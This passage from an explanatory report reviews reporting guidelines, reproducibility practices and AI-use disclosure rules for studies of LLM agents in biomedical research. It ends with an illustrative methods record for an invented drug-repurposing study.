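| Diagnostic accuracy | STARD-AI | A test of whether software finds cancers that a biopsy confirms |
| Small early study of decision support in live care | DECIDE-AI | The Boston study of AMIE |
| Randomised trial of an AI tool | CONSORT-AI | The Kenyan trial of AI Consult |
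| Protocol for such a trial | SPIRIT-AI | The plan for the Kenyan trial |

The examples show where each guideline would fit, not which one the researchers used.

TRIPOD-LLM and CHART both cover chatbots that answer medical questions. In *Reporting guidelines for studies involving generative artificial intelligence applications*, Huo, Collins and two colleagues recommend CHART whenever a model summarises evidence or gives health advice, and TRIPOD-LLM for a wider range of work, from building a model to predicting patients' outcomes. All four helped to write CHART. They also advise researchers reporting trials to keep using the ordinary guideline for trials. A trial of a language model needs more than one checklist. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of medical summaries, neither CONSORT-AI nor STARD-AI covers prompts, the instructions people give a model.

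Some studies fit none of the six guidelines. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) describes a fully computer-based test of how clinical models handle incomplete information. The team found no single guideline for such work, so they borrowed from DECIDE-AI, CONSORT-AI, SPIRIT-AI and STARD-AI. Drug-repurposing agents are also hard to fit. The first item in TRIPOD-LLM calls for the target population and the outcome the model predicts, but ChatDRex's list of ten drugs for Huntington's disease involves no patients or predicted outcome.

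### TRIPOD-LLM applied to an agent

Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, set out 19 main items with 50 subitems, of which 14 main items and 32 subitems apply to every study. These matter most for an agent:

| Item | What authors should report | What an agent study should add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5c | Dates of the oldest and newest text used to develop and evaluate the model | The release date of every database the agent searched |
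| 6a | The model's name, version and last date of training | Versions of the tools and of the code that connects them |
| 6c | How the model generated text, including prompts and settings | Results from repeated runs of the whole agent |
| 7c | How the team calculated the results, and when it ran a closed model | Every tool call, in order, with what came back |
| 14e and 14f | Whether the data and code are available | Whether an outsider can run the agent |
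| 19d | The intended use, the users and the degree of human oversight | What the human reviewers changed |

Careful authors can supply the third column voluntarily, but editors can't enforce it because the checklist doesn't include it. On variation between runs, item 6c mentions the consistency of a model's output, and item 7a suggests consistency as one measure of written answers, but neither requires authors to run a complete analysis several times and report how the conclusions differed. Item 6c also doesn't apply to a study classed only as an evaluation in a healthcare setting, so a hospital could follow the checklist without reporting the settings of a model in daily use.

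The lack of a step log is the most serious omission, because an agent can reach the same answer from different evidence. In *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two small language models searched for papers, decided whether the research supported a scientific claim, and cited sentences as evidence. In some runs, the search scores contained small numerical errors that the team had recorded from faulty graphics chips. Both with and without the errors, Google's Gemma model correctly answered that research supports a claim about a protein involved in the death of nerve cells. But it cited a sentence about how cells recycle their contents in one run and a sentence about how they sense the size of microbes in the other, and neither supports the claim.

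Across repeated tests, the errors changed Gemma's citations in 35 of 152 comparisons but never changed its verdict. That rate is higher than would be expected in ordinary use, because the team picked cases in which the errors had already altered the search results. In runs with the other model that were not selected this way, the errors made no more difference than rerunning the agent. Still, readers of a paper that reported only verdicts would not have seen any of the 35 changes.

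Another experiment shows that the log has to contain the version of the data the agent read. An agent used predicted scores to decide which compounds a laboratory should test for blocking hERG, a channel in heart cells whose blockage can cause dangerous heart rhythms. Faulty scores changed 39 of its decisions. Replacing the file after the agent had read it corrected none of them. When the team returned the agent to its state before it read the file and supplied verified scores, it corrected all 39. Authors who share only the final version of a data file may therefore be sharing data the agent never used.

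### The search for a guideline written for agents

REFINE, which a group of 57 contributors published in February 2026, is the closest so far to a reporting guideline for LLM agents. Its 44 items include the agent's tool use, document retrieval, memory within a session and randomness of output. *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (2026) recommends combining it with CONSORT-AI for a randomised trial. About two-thirds of the group came from radiology-related AI, and nobody outside the group tried the checklist before release. REFINE covers language models in general and has no section on long chains of actions.

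The EQUATOR Network, which promotes good reporting of health research, keeps a register of guidelines in preparation. In August 2026, the AI section of its *Reporting guidelines under development for other study designs* listed none for agents. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) has written guidance for healthcare agents, but it covers their design and use, not what papers should report. TRIPOD-LLM may be updated to cover agents before a new guideline appears, since Gallifant and colleagues planned to review it every three months and direct authors to the latest version online.

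### How completely authors report

Of the study types audited, trials follow reporting guidelines most closely. Martindale and colleagues (2024) checked 65 randomised trials of AI tools against the CONSORT-AI reporting guideline and found that the median trial met 90% of the items, although only ten trials mentioned using it. The algorithm version and access to the code were among the details most often missing.

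Reports on language models give much less detail. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* reviews eight studies. Five gave part of their prompts and three gave none, and only one of the eight cited a guideline for language models. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to 23 studies in kidney medicine and found that authors often left out how they prompted the model and seldom shared code.

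*Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), the largest audit of agent studies, comes from programming and covers 325 experiments in 146 peer-reviewed papers. Authors gave the exact version of the software around the model in 15 experiments (5%) and the date in five (2%). They shared a record of every attempt in 31 (10%). Biomedical authors may do better, but a reader trying to reproduce a drug ranking would need the same details.

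*Coding-Free and Privacy-Preserving Agentic Framework for Data-Driven Clinical Research* (2026) gives editors a reason for caution about using a language model to check submissions. An agent wrote three research reports with the help of a 28-item checklist, and both a language model and human reviewers scored the reports against it. The model gave an average of 96% and the humans 82%, a gap of about four items per report. The model often overlooked faulty figures, and it accepted code that was "available upon request", while the humans wanted a public repository.

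### What a reviewer should be able to run

The software rule at *Bioinformatics* mainly serves people who want to use a tool, while the rules at Nature Portfolio journals and *The BMJ* help people who want to check a result. *Bioinformatics*, which publishes many new tools, requires that new software be free for non-commercial users and stay available for two years after publication. Nature Portfolio journals, such as *Nature Methods*, ask authors to give editors and reviewers any custom code that is central to a paper's main claims, and to state how readers can get it. Their software checklist also asks for installation instructions and a small dataset for a trial run. *The BMJ* announced mandatory sharing of data and code in 2024.

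None of these rules guarantees that an agent will still work. An agent may depend on a commercial model that its supplier retires within the two years, or on a database that changes every month. Even ordinary research code often fails. Samuel and Mietchen (2024) tried to rerun notebooks (files that combine code with its results) from biomedical papers. Of 15,817 Python notebooks that listed the software they needed, 1,203 (8%) ran without error and 879 (6%) reproduced the original results. The reruns were automated, so a person might have been able to fix some of the others by hand.

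*Agentic-J* (2026) describes an agent for analysing microscope images that is distributed in a container, a package holding a program and the software it needs. The container prevents many installation failures, but it can't preserve a model that runs on another company's computers. Sharing code may also not be enough to let others repeat a study when the data are private. *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026) gives dated model versions, the day of the run, all the prompts and the full code, but outsiders still can't repeat the analysis because it used a university's internal grant records.

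Reviewers of an agent should ideally be able to replay the saved responses from each tool and model, and also run the agent live. The replay would show whether the reported results follow from what the agent received. The live run would show whether the agent still works and how much its answers vary. Authors should pay for the model and provide anonymous access, since reviewers who had to open an account could reveal who they were. Journals don't generally demand all of this. *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-Code) for code repositories* (Pollard, Sounack and colleagues, 2026) sets out plans for a more specific code standard, a checklist for prediction studies, though it wasn't written with agents in mind.

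### AI use and the authors' responsibility

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) writes recommendations that many medical journals follow. ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI in January. According to *Use of AI by Authors*, journals should require authors to disclose at submission whether they used AI to produce the work, and authors who did should describe how in both the cover letter and the paper. An AI system can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work. Authors remain responsible for everything they submit, including the accuracy of text that a model wrote, and should not cite AI-generated material as a primary source. Failing to disclose AI use may count as misconduct in some circumstances.

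ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* also tells editors and reviewers not to upload a manuscript to an AI system that can't assure confidentiality, unless the authors explicitly agree. Under another January change, at least one academic author in a collaboration between universities and companies should have accessed the primary data and be able to take part in the analysis. An author who has read only an agent's summary would not meet that standard.

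Individual journals add their own details. The Royal Society's *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies* requires a published statement of which parts of the work AI generated. PJOHNS, a Philippine journal of head and neck surgery, requires more detail when AI is used for analysis or code. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence* requires the full prompt, the date and time of the query, and the tool and its version. That rule suits a chatbot that answers one question, but an agent may send a model hundreds of prompts that software has assembled from earlier results. Authors would have to supply the log for the disclosure to be useful.

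Disclosure depends on authors' honesty, and few report using AI. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) summarises two research letters on submissions to JAMA Network and BMJ journals, in which 3.3% to 5.7% of authors reported using AI. The share who actually used it is probably higher. At the JAMA journals, 68% of the disclosed uses were for correcting or refining language.

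Invented references are the best-known result of unchecked AI writing. Walters and Wilder (2023) had ChatGPT write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references. GPT-3.5 had made up 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. Newer agents that search before they write should invent fewer, but *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that their references still frequently fail checks for working links, relevance and accuracy. A journal can detect nonexistent papers automatically, but real sources that don't support the text citing them, like the two irrelevant sentences that Gemma cited, are much harder to catch because somebody has to read them.

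### Good reports of weak tests

An author can complete every checklist item and still describe a poor study. Gallifant and colleagues state that TRIPOD-LLM "is not a quality appraisal tool", and EQUATOR Network's *Reporting guideline for the use of generative artificial intelligence tools* gives the same warning about reporting guidelines in general. *The TRIPOD-LLM Statement*, a completed form from a 2026 paper, consists of page numbers and "N/A". It shows readers where the test is described, but not whether the test was hard enough.

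Ferber and colleagues tested an oncology agent on 20 simulated cases. A perfect report would state the number of cases, that they were simulated and who graded them, but the study would still be small and include no real patients. Ahn (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, finds that many claims about discovery agents still rest on preprints, narrow benchmarks or simulations. Better reporting helps by making such weaknesses easier to see, but editors still have to act on them.

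Journals that follow the ICMJE expect researchers to register a clinical trial publicly before the first participant enrols, which makes it harder to hide an unwelcome result. There is no equally firm rule that authors must run a trial before suggesting that clinicians could use a tool, but the ICMJE does tell authors to avoid conclusions that their data don't adequately support. An editor who applied this strictly would have asked for a change to the ChatDRex paper, which offers the tool to clinicians without testing whether its suggestions help patients.

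Peer review can't certify software for care, so a hospital can treat a published study as evidence to examine but not as permission to use the tool. Typically, two or three reviewers read a manuscript and advise an editor whether to publish it. They may never open the software, and nobody asks them to check how it behaves with a particular hospital's records. Their advice applies to the version in the paper. If the supplier later replaces the model, the journal has no duty to test the new one and no power to withdraw the product.

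### What "research use only" achieves

Authors often add that a tool is for research use only. Readers can see from this statement what the authors think they have tested, and an editor can cite it as grounds for removing claims about treatment from the abstract. Item 19d of TRIPOD-LLM serves a similar purpose because authors use it to report the intended use, the user and the level of oversight.

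The statement at the end of the paper does little to control how people use the work. Anyone can download public code, and a doctor can still prescribe a drug off-label. The statement also doesn't settle the software's legal status, particularly if the same paper presents clinicians as users.

A specific warning is more useful than a label. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* says in its abstract, discussion and ethics section that it makes no claim about deployment or patients' outcomes. A repurposing paper could state beside its ranking table that a high score doesn't mean a drug is likely to work and that the study involved no patients. A doctor who reads only the table would then see the warning.

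### A methods record for a repurposing study

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, lists records that conventional validation often lacks, including the sources the agent retrieved, its tool calls and plans, the versions of its prompts, and every human intervention. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a system that also saves the model's full input before each call. It records both the model name the researcher requested and the one the supplier reported, because a supplier can change which model a name refers to.

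The record below applies these ideas to an invented study in which an agent ranks 100 approved drugs as possible treatments for Huntington's disease, and a laboratory tests the top ten on nerve cells.

| Part of the record | Example entry |
| --- | --- |
| Question and use | Which ten drugs to test first on cells; not for choosing treatment |
| Model | Requested name, supplier's reported name, settings and end of training data; runs on 3–5 March 2026 |
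| Agent software | Archived version of the code, all prompts and the list of permitted tools |
| Databases | Name, release and access date of each; one search returned only its first 100 results |
| Identity checks | A chemist matched every drug to its accession number and corrected one name |
| Runs | Twelve started, ten finished; two stopped when a database went offline |
| Variation | Seven drugs reached the top ten in every finished run; final order by average rank |
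| Step log | Every model input, tool call, response and error, in order |
| Human decisions | A pharmacologist replaced one drug that the laboratory couldn't buy |
| Comparison | Ten drugs picked at random from the other 90; laboratory staff didn't know which list a drug came from |
| Laboratory results | Doses, controls and outcomes for all 20 drugs, including those with no effect |
| Access | Code and saved responses in a public archive; one database's licence prevents copying, so reviewers get a private link |
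| AI in the paper | A model edited the English; two named authors checked every reference |

Most of this is easy to save during the run, and some of it is impossible to reconstruct afterwards. The failed runs matter because a team that kept only its best run could make an unstable agent look reliable. The entry on variation should also cover more than whether the wording matched. The Agentic-J paper suggests comparing whether two runs used the same sequence of tools and whether they led to the same biological result, since an agent can reach an equally good answer through different steps.

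The comparison with random drugs is the only entry that would not have come from a general checklist. Without it, three successes in ten would be as hard to interpret as Co-Scientist's three in five against leukaemia cells. The log of a study that uses patients' records would contain private information, so the researchers would have to keep it in a secure archive and let reviewers inspect it there.
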